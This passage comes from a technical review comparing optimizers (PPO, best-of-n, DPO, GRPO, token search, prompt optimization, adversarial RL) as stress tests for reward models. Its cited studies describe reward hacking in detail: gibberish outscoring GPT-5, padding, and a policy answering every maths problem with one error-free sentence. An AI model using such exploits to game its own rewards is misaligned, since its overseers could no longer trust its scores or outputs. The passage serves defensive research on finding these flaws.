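Which responses PPO can find also depends on the text it can search. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with GRPO and no KL penalty against the reward model that then ranked first on RewardBench 2. Before scoring each answer, they replaced every token with another according to a fixed random table, which turned fluent text into gibberish. After training, the model's gibberish scored 43.8 on average, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.5. All 800 gibberish responses they evaluated outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5, so unfamiliar text alone was not enough to earn a high score. Ordinary PPO starts from fluent text and is penalized for leaving it, so it would be very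 unlikely to find these responses.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n trains nothing, so its reach depends on what the starting policy already produces. As with random fuzzing, if each draw contains a certain exploit with probability p, the chance that at least one of the n responses contains it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An exploit with probability p = 0.005 per draw has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in n = 16 draws, 27% in 64 and 99% in 1,000. If the probability per draw is one in a million, the chance is only 0.1% even with 1,000 draws.

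Best-of-n returns an exploit only if it is among the n responses and outscores the rest. Testers can find exploits that rank lower by reading several of the top responses to each prompt, since they have already generated and scored them.

Suppose all scores are different, and rank the starting policy's responses by score. A random response is equally likely to fall at any percentile u between 0 and 1. The best of n falls at u with density nu^(n−1), so its KL divergence from the starting policy is

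$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The last step holds because log u averages −1/n for the best of n samples. The KL divergence is 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Over that range, the chance of drawing the exploit that has probability 0.005 per sample rises from 8% to 99%, so a modest increase in KL can reflect a much larger search.

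Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, because a language model has a finite number of responses and may draw the same one twice. Many earlier papers had used the formula as an exact value. In their simplest example, the original policy gives one of two answers with equal probability. The best-of-n policy's KL divergence from it can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, which is usually true for long answers but not for one-word answers.

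Best-of-n cannot return a response that the starting policy almost never gives. Lin and Zhang (2026) make this point about good responses in *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*. They tested a model on harmful requests where an attacker had already written the start of a compliant answer. The attack succeeded 54% of the time with ordinary sampling and 34% of the time when a reward model chose the best of 64 responses. Selection can't recover a safe answer that is missing from the candidates, and for the same reason it can't find a missing exploit of the reward model.

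### The optimum that these methods share

With a KL penalty of weight τ (β in most papers on DPO), the objective that PPO tries to maximize for a single prompt is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \tau\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The best possible policy has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\tau}$$

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = τ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + τ log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

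$$\tau\log Z - \tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. This optimum is the starting policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), then rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose an exploit has a starting probability of 0.5% and scores 3 points above every other response, all of which score the same. At τ = 1, its weight grows by a factor of about 20 and its probability rises to 9%. At τ = 0.5, its probability rises to 67%. A tester who uses only a strong KL penalty may therefore see little of an exploit that would dominate under a weaker one.

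Computing π* directly would require summing over every possible response. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how closely sampling can approximate it. One method, soft best-of-n, draws n responses and picks one at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with its score. The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, which sets n to 1 plus a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.

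The analysis assumes that each score has been converted to a percentile u. The optimum's density is then proportional to e^(λu), where λ sets how strongly the score counts. Best-of-Poisson's density is (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)), which has nearly the same shape. When both have the same average percentile, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence exceeds the optimum's by at most 0.007 nats. Ordinary best-of-n also comes close. At n = 16, its divergence is 1.835 nats, compared with 1.833 for the optimum with the same average percentile.

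Running both best-of-n and PPO can still be useful despite these results, because percentiles leave out how far apart the scores are. Best-of-16 returns the top-ranked exploit with probability 0.005 in 8% of cases, whether it scores 3 points or 10 points above the rest. In the reweighted policy at τ = 1, the exploit's probability is 9% with a 3-point gap and 99% with a 10-point gap. PPO's objective therefore favors a rare response with an extreme score more strongly than best-of-n does, provided that the policy ever produces it. In practice, PPO may also stop well short of the optimum.

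Khalaf and colleagues also describe how, as n grows, true quality can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The outcome depends on whether true quality improves or worsens with the score at the bottom and at the top of the ranking. According to their theorem, any bounded measure of true quality changes direction at most once, but this claim is too general.

Suppose the lowest-scoring 90% of responses have a true quality of 0.5, the next 9% have 0, the next 0.99% have 1, and the top 0.01% have 0. Under best-of-n, the average true quality of the selected response falls from 0.46 at n = 1 to 0.24 at n = 17, climbs to 0.94 at n = 500, and drops to 0.37 at n = 10,000. This average changes direction at most once as n grows if true quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A reward model with several flaws may not meet that condition, so a good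 result at n = 500 doesn't rule out a rarer exploit that lowers quality at larger n.

### Direct preference methods

DPO aims at the same optimum by a different route. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the rearranged equation, which expresses the score through the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)} + \tau\log Z(x)$$

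The term with Z(x) cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only score differences. The usual reward model loss then becomes a loss for the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\tau\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \tau\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates on pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Other direct methods use different losses. IPO penalizes the squared distance from a fixed margin between the two responses, and SLiC stops increasing the margin once it is large enough.

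In the original DPO procedure, the starting policy writes pairs of responses and people label which one they prefer. DPO therefore tests a given reward model only if that model, rather than people, labels the pairs.

DPO's result depends on how the reward model's scores are turned into labels. If the preferred response is sampled with the Bradley-Terry probability, then with enough varied pairs DPO's target is the π* for that reward model. If the higher-scoring response is always labeled as preferred, a gap of 0.1 points produces the same label as a gap of 10. The DPO loss can then keep falling as the policy makes the preferred response more likely relative to the other, so the result no longer reflects the size of the reward model's error.

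Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs, which limits what it can reveal about the reward model. In 10,000 pairs from the starting policy, an exploit with a probability of 0.005 appears in about 100. An exploit with a probability of one in a million has only a 2% chance of appearing. The tester could generate and label new pairs after each round of training, which would let DPO follow a flaw in stages, as PPO does.

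The pairs also leave much of the policy undetermined. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two in opposite orders. If the starting policy gives those two equal probability, any policy that keeps them equal minimizes the loss. Such a policy could give them 50% each, or 1% each and 98% to the third response, which appears in no pair. In a small simulation with one labelled pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

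This can mislead testers. If a DPO-trained policy produces a bad response that the reward model never scored, the reward model might well have given it a low score. The tester has to score the response with the reward model before counting it as evidence of a flaw.

### Token search

When responses are very short, a tester can try all of them. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" "LOVE" and "felicity" were among the top answers for one model. The rankings differed a lot between models trained for similar purposes, and the models tended to overvalue common tokens. Some also scored words for identity groups far too low, whereas an optimizer that raises the score finds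 responses that are scored too high.

An exhaustive search can't miss a high-scoring response within its limits, which no other method here can promise. But with 128,000 tokens there are already 16 billion two-token responses. For longer text, Christian and colleagues used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a search guided by the reward model's gradients. The reward model represents each position in the text as a list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other. Write g_{i,v} for the derivative of the score with respect to the entry for token v at position i. Replacing the current token y_i with v changes the score by roughly

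$$g_{i,v} - g_{i,y_i}$$

One gradient calculation estimates how much every possible token replacement at every position would change the reward, which covers 2.6 million replacements for a 20-token response. The estimate is often wrong, because a derivative describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one. The search therefore scores a sample of the most promising replacements, keeps the best and repeats.

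This method needs access to the reward model's weights, but it can reach text that the starting policy would practically never write. If the starting policy gives each token of a 20-token string a probability of 1 in 1,000, best-of-n would need around 10⁶⁰ draws to find that string. A policy that always returned it would have a KL divergence of 138 nats from the starting policy, compared with 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000.

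High-scoring text found in this way may be nonsense. *∇-Reasoner* (2026) warns that following the gradient can move a response away from the kinds of text on which the reward model is well calibrated, and it keeps the search close to text that is probable under the language model. Lin and Zhang found that reward model gradients can be noisy. An earlier method that used these gradients to adjust token probabilities directly often produced incoherent text, and reduced a helpfulness rating from 8.03 to 7.34. Lin and Zhang's own method uses the gradient to help choose a token, which it inserts only where the language model is uncertain what comes next. The language model then continues the text, and the method keeps the highest-scoring of several attempts.

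A tester could use both kinds of search. Unrestricted search shows how badly the reward model can fail on any text, while restricted search is more likely to find exploits that a trained policy might also adopt. Neither is good at finding flaws that depend on a whole argument, such as rewarding a confident, well-organized proof of something false, because changing one token at a time will often lower such a text's score before raising it.

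### Prompt optimization

A prompt optimizer rewrites the instructions given to a language model. *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search* (2023) describes a procedure in which a language model criticizes the current prompt based on the errors made under it. This criticism serves as the gradient. The model then edits the prompt to address the criticism and writes paraphrases of the result. The procedure tests these candidates on examples, keeps the best few and repeats. It doesn't need access to any model's weights. For stress-testing, the reward model's score would replace the usual measure of accuracy.

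Prompt optimization is good at finding flaws that a short instruction can describe, such as "give five reasons for every claim". One edit to the prompt can change every answer at once, even to a kind of answer that was very rare before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which a language model judged other models' explanations. A revised prompt that copied the judge's preferred vocabulary raised the pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

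The tester can read the winning prompt, which often makes the exploit easier to recognize than one stored in a model's weights. But this method is poorly suited to finding exploits that are hard to put into words, like the gibberish strings. Limiting prompt length also does little to limit how much behaviour can change, since one line may change almost every answer.

### Higher scores, less variety

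Responses usually become more alike as optimization gets stronger. Reducing τ in the reweighted policy shifts probability towards the highest-scoring responses until they have almost all of it. Increasing n in best-of-n has a similar effect.

In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how GRPO training changed a coding model's success rate. On one set of programming problems, the chance of solving a problem in a single attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. They conclude that some correct solutions that the original model rarely produced had become almost unattainable.

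Rare exploits may disappear in the same way. Once PPO has trained the policy to pad its answers because padding raises the reward, a thousand answers from the final policy may all show that same exploit. Testers can recover some variety by saving the policy at several points during training and examining answers from each.

Bagirov and colleagues suggest another remedy, training the policy for the best score among k attempts. Their method considers every possible group of k responses from a larger batch and credits each member with the group's highest score. The policy loses little from a low-scoring response if another in the group scores well, so it has less reason to abandon unusual attempts. They developed the method to solve more programming problems, but it also suits a tester who needs only one of many attempts to expose a flaw.

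### Five responses and two reward models

Wahi compares three of these methods in an example small enough to calculate exactly. A policy has five possible responses, and two reward models score them differently.

| Response | Starting probability | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
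| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Reward model A overrates two rare responses, d and e. Reward model B overrates a, which the starting policy gives half the time.

The reweighted policy π* stands in for PPO, and a restricted family of policies stands in for prompt optimization. Each policy in this family comes from multiplying the five probabilities by exp(−t), 1, exp(t), exp(1.5t) and exp(2t), then rescaling them. The optimizer picks the t between −2 and 2 that gives the highest average score. The table gives the recalculated averages.

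| Policy | A: score | A: true quality | B: score | B: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.751 | 0.309 |
| Reweighted, τ = 1/6 | 0.785 | 0.666 | 0.873 | 0.187 |
| Reweighted, τ = 1/20 | 0.923 | 0.398 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.003 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.999 | 0.102 | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| Restricted family | 0.792 | 0.603 | 0.870 | 0.042 |

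Under reward model A, moderate optimization more than doubles true quality. Best-of-8 returns the good response c 55% of the time and the exploit e only 4% of the time, so a tester who stopped there might approve the reward model. By n = 1,000, best-of-n returns e 99% of the time and true quality has collapsed. The restricted family returns e only 11% of the time even at its limit, so it is a poor test for this flaw.

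Under reward model B, all three methods make the policy worse. Best-of-8 lowers true quality almost to zero, although under A it gives the highest true quality of any n. The restricted family does nearly as badly, because it needs only a small change to make a common response even more common. A method's limited reach therefore doesn't protect against a flaw close to the starting policy.

The example shows that the ranking of methods can depend on where the flaw lies, but it can't show which method is strongest in practice. A real language model can give far more than five responses, and a real prompt wouldn't follow such a tidy formula. The example also leaves out the difficulty of training, which might keep PPO from finding e at all.

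### Distance from the starting policy

The optimizer that moves furthest from the starting policy does not always expose the most error in the reward model. Wahi gives an example with three responses, all with a true quality of 0. The reward model gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. The starting policy chooses each response a third of the time, so its average score is 0.33 too high.

Suppose one optimizer can only stay at the starting policy or move to probabilities of 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15. The move has a KL divergence of 0.280 nats but reduces the overestimate to 0.15. If the optimizer maximizes the score, it will stay at the starting policy. A second optimizer can move to probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, which raises the overestimate to 0.40 with a divergence of only 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as much. The first optimizer can move further from the starting policy but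 exploits the flaw less, because its only available move reduces the overestimate.

KL divergence does limit how much the overestimate can change. If the reward model's errors all lie within a range of width M, Wahi notes that the average error of a policy π can differ from that of the starting policy by at most

$$M\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

In the three-response example, M is 1, so the limits are 0.37 for the longer move and 0.08 for the shorter one. The actual changes are a fall of 0.18 and a rise of 0.07. The limit is informative only for small moves, because at 1.8 nats, the most that best-of-16 can reach, it allows a change of 0.96M, which is almost the full range of possible errors.

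## Whether different optimizers find different flaws

Several optimizers are more useful than one only if they expose different flaws. The direct way to check is to list the exploits each optimizer finds against the same reward model and count how many appear on more than one list, but researchers have rarely done this. They usually measure the average true quality of each optimizer's output, and different kinds of optimizers often look similar by that measure. More recent experiments, some of which also examine the outputs themselves, show bigger differences.

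### Similar curves

Gao and colleagues made an early comparison of PPO and best-of-n in 2022. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimized against the smaller models with both methods.

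In both cases true quality rose and then fell. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and set the starting policy's average quality to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

$$Q_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad Q_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size. Quality peaks where the derivative is zero, which is at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = exp(α/β − 1) for PPO. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, PPO would peak at 20 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

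The two methods looked very different in a plot of quality against KL divergence, because PPO used far more KL for the same gain. They looked much more alike in a plot of quality against the score of the reward model being optimized. PPO began with a wider gap between score and quality but reached a higher peak in quality.

Some similarity is to be expected from the mathematics. Best-of-n looks only at scores, so it chooses between two responses with equal scores in the same proportions as the starting policy. The reweighted policy π*, which is the ideal result of PPO with a KL penalty, does the same, because it multiplies the probabilities of both responses by the same factor. For either policy, the average true quality on a given prompt is

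$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q] = \sum_s \pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[Q \mid s]$$

Here π(s) is the probability that the policy returns a response with score s, and the last term is the average quality of the starting policy's responses with that score. If two such policies return each score equally often, they also return each exploit equally often, so there is no benefit to running both. Any difference must come from how often they return each score, or from real PPO training that does not reach π*.

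Real training often ends up somewhere else, and then similar averages can hide different exploits. Suppose a reward model gives 2 extra points for padding and 2 for flattery, and each lowers true quality by 1. If PPO learns to pad and best-of-n picks flattering answers, both raise the score by a net 1 point and lower true quality by 1. They land on the same point on the graph, but a tester who ran both would find two flaws instead of one.

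Direct preference methods produce a similar rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* trained language models of three sizes to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset. With weak penalties, models did best after about a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO was less prone to this than DPO and SLiC.

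Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO fitted these DPO, IPO and SLiC results with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL. But a curve quadratic in d (the square root of KL), the shape that had fitted best-of-n, did about as well as the PPO formula. The three methods trained directly on labelled pairs, so they had no common reward model. Quality still rose and then fell, so this pattern alone is weak evidence that different optimizers exploit the same flaws.

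The same experiments do suggest one way weak tests might converge on the same flaws. An answer's length was a better predictor of how much training had raised its probability for the smallest model and for models that had to stay close to their starting point. The researchers hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features. If so, several optimizers with small models and small budgets may all find that the reward model favours long answers, but miss subtler flaws.

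### One reward model, two verdicts

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two Skywork process reward models and one from Qwen. Process reward models score each step of a solution, here to a math problem. The researchers made fixed edits to existing solutions, searched for tokens that raised the scores of wrong solutions, and trained a language model with GRPO to earn high scores. The Skywork models estimate the chance that a solution will succeed, so the researchers used the score after the last step. The Qwen model looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score.

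The token search started with eight wrong solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. It used gradients to select 1, 50 or 100 tokens to add to all eight.

| Test | Skywork-1.5B | Skywork-7B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with no added tokens | 0.237 | 0.287 | 0.658 |
| Score with 1 added token | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.355 |
| Score with 50 added tokens | 0.576 | 0.352 | 0.354 |
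| Score with 100 added tokens | 0.954 | 0.346 | 0.437 |
| Score during GRPO training | Above 0.8 | Not run | 1.0 |
| Accuracy during GRPO training | At most 3–4% | Not run | Fell to 0% |

The search worked very well against Skywork-1.5B. The same 100 tokens also raised the average score on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Against Qwen-7B, every set of tokens produced a lower score than using no tokens, and Tiwari and colleagues describe this model as resisting the optimization entirely.

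GRPO led to the opposite conclusion. The Qwen model's score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, while accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no wrong step, so no part of it received a low score.

The token search couldn't have found this exploit because it could only add text to a solution that already contained a mistake, and the mistake could keep the lowest step score down. The two methods differed in what they were allowed to change, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is better than gradient search in general. A token search that could delete the solution might have found the same exploit. Testers should let at least one optimizer replace the whole response.

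The search may also have been too weak. Adding one token lowered the Qwen model's average score from 0.658 to 0.355, but another token might have raised it. A tester could try every token in the vocabulary, as Christian and colleagues did for one-word answers. Without that check, a failed search could mean that the reward model is robust or that the search got stuck.

Against Skywork-1.5B, the two optimizers seem to have exploited similar weaknesses. The token search mostly added formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". GRPO produced elaborate but wrong solutions. To find out how much of GRPO's gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The language model had averaged 0.246 before training, so rewording removed about 43% of the gain.

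This would have been hard to predict from the fixed edits, because rewording ordinary solutions usually changed their scores by less than 0.1. Those edits were tested on Skywork-7B, not the 1.5B model, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a reward model can be sensitive to the wording an optimizer selects even when rewording ordinary solutions barely changes their scores.

Another fixed edit did hint at the Qwen model's problem. Removing the question lowered its average score by only 0.07, so a solution could score well without a question. The one-sentence reply also ignores the question. Adding an unsupported assumption to a solution lowered the Qwen model's average by 0.78 but Skywork-7B's by only 0.15. The fixed edits, which needed the least compute of the three tests, therefore found different weaknesses in different reward models, and one of those weaknesses pointed towards an exploit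 that the token search missed.

Tiwari and colleagues did not match test conditions closely enough to rank the methods. They ran GRPO on only two of the three reward models. The token search placed its tokens after the solution for Skywork but before it for Qwen. It also used eight fixed solutions, whereas GRPO generated new ones throughout training. The methods also had different budgets. The experiment does show that a reward model can pass a token search and still fail badly under reinforcement learning.

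### The model being trained also matters

More closely related algorithms can also produce different results. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained four base models on a dataset of conversations. They used PPO, GRPO, DPO and advantage actor-critic (A2C), which resembles PPO but doesn't clip its updates. They built a reward model from each base model and tracked the reward model's score during training. They also used GPT-5-nano to judge how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting policy.

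The study mainly tested a method for limiting extreme scores, but the table covers only the runs without it. "Exploitation" means the score rose while the win rate fell or failed to improve, and "collapse" means both fell sharply.

| Base model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Exploitation | Exploitation, then collapse | Mild exploitation near the end |
| Gemma2-9B | Exploitation, then collapse | Exploitation, then collapse | Mild exploitation near the end |
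| Llama3.1-8B | Exploitation, then collapse | No clear exploitation | Sustained exploitation |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | None | None | None that lasted |

A tester who used only A2C would have found nothing wrong with the reward model built from Llama. But GRPO exploited that reward model for most of its run, and the win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 while the score kept rising. On the two Gemma models, though, GRPO was more stable than A2C.

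Some of these differences may come from the settings. On Llama, A2C's learning rate was half of PPO's and a twentieth of GRPO's, so A2C may have changed the policy too slowly to reach the exploit. The fairest comparison is on Gemma2-9B, where PPO and GRPO had the same policy learning rate and the same amount of training data. PPO's win rate there fell to zero, while GRPO's declined only slightly. Changing the base model also changed the reward model, so the lack of exploitation on Qwen could be due to a better reward model, a different policy, or both.

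Bad answers are evidence of a flaw in the reward model only when they earn high scores. When A2C trained Gemma2-2B, the score first rose from about 4.5 to 5.5 while the win rate fell, which is evidence of such a flaw. The score then dropped to about 1.7 and the win rate to 0.40. The policy's bad answers were no longer earning high scores, so they showed a failure of training instead. Fu and colleagues link such failures to the second network in PPO and A2C, which has trouble predicting very large rewards and which GRPO doesn't have.

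The reported PPO exploits were of three kinds. The first was incoherent text full of high-scoring words, such as a nearly meaningless answer made from technical and aerospace terms. The second was excessive length. The third was text on the right topic that didn't answer the question. For example, when asked to compare the prices of Caribbean and Las Vegas trips, the model wrote at length about Caribbean travel and left out the comparison. No similar list was reported for A2C or GRPO, so we can't tell whether they led to the same exploits.

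On Llama, the reward model ranked the DPO and GRPO policies in the wrong order. It gave the DPO policy a lower score, even though that policy had a much higher win rate, 0.74 against 0.52. A tester can look for such reversals in any set of policies, including those that, like the DPO policy, were not trained against the reward model.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that take both images and text on a reward with a deliberately obvious flaw. It gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They ran three algorithms, GRPO, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and DAPO, which is a variant of GRPO with separate upper and lower limits on how far each update can go. A larger model judged what share of the resulting answers exploited the reward.

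Across models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, this share was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO. With DAPO it fell as the models grew, from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion. DAPO was about as strong a test as RLOO on the smallest model and a weaker one than GRPO on the largest.

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's resistance to how it calculates advantages. RLOO compares each reward with the average of the others in its group, while GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the phrase. RLOO gives it an advantage of 5 − (−1) = 6, and GRPO gives it about 2.65. If the bonus were 50 points instead of 5, the advantage would rise to 51 under RLOO but stay at about 2.65 under GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation dampens the effect of a rare, extreme reward, which makes GRPO safer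 for ordinary training but possibly slower to expose such a flaw in a stress test.

The experiment measures how strongly each algorithm exploits a flaw. It can't show whether different algorithms would find different flaws, because the reward had only one winning response. The reward was also a fixed rule, not a learned model.

Some bad answers come from the starting policy and would have appeared without any optimization. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate the share of exploits only among answers that score higher than the starting policy's answer to the same prompt. A test with several optimizers could use the same filter to avoid counting the starting policy's faults as an optimizer's findings.

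### Counting known loopholes

To compare what optimizers find, researchers need a list of flaws known in advance. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built such lists for 72 simulated sets of rules. Thirty-two of the sets came from real regulations whose loopholes authorities later closed, such as the rules on drug patents. Another 20 contained loopholes the researchers planted, and the other 20 contained the same loopholes in fictional worlds.

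A language model wrote plans for scoring well under the rules. A second model worked out which actions each plan involved and what score they would earn. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system added a rule against it. Fixing a compiler bug similarly keeps random tests from finding it again.

Liu and colleagues gave four methods the same number of attempts. The first was reinforcement learning with a variant of GRPO. The second, best-of-n, generated all its plans at once, without access to the added rules. The third, iterative prompting, had access to the rules but did not change the model's weights. The fourth, evolutionary prompt search, used a language model to combine and alter a population of candidates. The table shows the average percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

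| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Fictional versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| Best-of-n | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary prompt search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |

No method was best on every test. Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations but ranked third on the fictional versions, where best-of-n led. Evolutionary search was narrowly ahead on the planted loopholes. A tester who chose a method by its results on the real regulations would therefore have missed two better methods for the fictional versions.

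The percentages only loosely limit how much the two methods' findings overlap. On the real regulations, reinforcement learning found 61.3% of the loopholes and best-of-n found 53.8%. These add up to about 115%, so on average at least 15% of the loopholes must have been found by both methods. But best-of-n might have found nothing that reinforcement learning missed, so the two together could have found anywhere from 61.3% to 100% of the loopholes. Liu and colleagues don't report how many loopholes both methods found, although this would be easy to count from the records of such an experiment.

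A single broad plan can also match many loopholes at once, so the number of loopholes matched can overstate the number of separate discoveries. In a simulation of airline tickets, one plan from reinforcement learning included booking "hidden city" flights, carrying only hand luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts separate, among other tricks. It matched nine of the ten changes that had closed real loopholes, and so counted as nine loopholes found.

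The methods also produced different kinds of plans. A language model rated each plan's severity and feasibility from 1 to 4. On the real regulations, evolutionary search averaged 2.9 for severity but only 1.9 for feasibility, while reinforcement learning averaged 1.9 for severity and 2.8 for feasibility. Liu and colleagues suspect that the severe plans often relied on invented details. Comparing only the most alarming plans would have been misleading.

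Changing the settings, base model or training data within one method often mattered as much as changing the method. Reinforcement learning on four other base models found 46% to 52% of the loopholes in the real regulations, compared with 61% for the original model. In three of those regulations, raising the sampling temperature (how much randomness the model uses when writing) from 0.3 to 1.5 increased the share of loopholes found from 57% to 80%. The best model trained on real regulations beat models trained on either planted set by more than 15 percentage points. A mixed team of optimizers should therefore be compared with several runs of one optimizer with varied settings and base models, not just several copies of the same run.

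These rewards came from written rules and a simulator, not a learned reward model. The results show that the best method can change with the target, but the percentages may not carry over to learned reward models.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies search in a more unusual way, by adding random noise to the language model's weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues applied this to models with billions of weights. In each round they made 30 noisy copies, measured the reward R_n that each copy earned, and moved the weights θ towards the better copies:

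$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

Here N is the number of copies, ε_n is the noise added to copy n, Z_n is that copy's reward in standard deviations relative to the group's average, and α sets the step size. Each copy always chose its most probable next token, so the copies' outputs differed only because their weights did.

Qiu and colleagues trained models to give concise answers and report that reinforcement learning tended to exploit the reward unless they added a penalty, while evolution strategies kept the model's behaviour reasonable. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning looks for one good set of weights, while evolution strategies look for a region where most nearby weights also do well. An exploit that only one in 30 noisy copies of the model can carry out adds little to the average reward.

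This would make evolution strategies a weak choice as the only stress test, since an optimizer that avoids exploits won't expose them. But they could find flaws that other methods miss. PPO needs to sample an exploit before it can reinforce it, whereas a noisy copy might make an improbable answer the most probable one. An exploit found this way would probably survive small changes to the weights. Qiu and colleagues' experiments didn't test these possibilities with a learned reward model.

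### A different objective

Changing what the optimizer maximizes can expose far more than running it for longer. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy can raise its score by giving better answers, so much of the effort goes into responses that reveal no flaw. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, changed the objective to favour responses that a second reward model scores badly. Their method, Adv-RM, uses RLOO to maximize

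$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

R₁ is the reward model under test and R₂ is the other, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The objective applies only when a response's R₁ score is above the starting policy's average for that prompt, and responses below that level get a much lower reward. If λ is 10, a response that scores 1 on R₁ and −2 on R₂ gets a reward of 21, while one that scores 2 on both gets −18. The policy therefore learns to write answers on which the two models disagree.

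Bukharin and colleagues compared this attack with two simpler ones on three leading reward models. One replaced words with synonyms. The other optimized the score in the ordinary way, but for three times as many steps as it took to reach the best policy. An attack succeeded if, of two responses, the reward model scored one higher and human judges preferred the other.

| Reward model | Synonym replacement | Ordinary optimization | Adv-RM |
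|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 13% | 24% | 83% |
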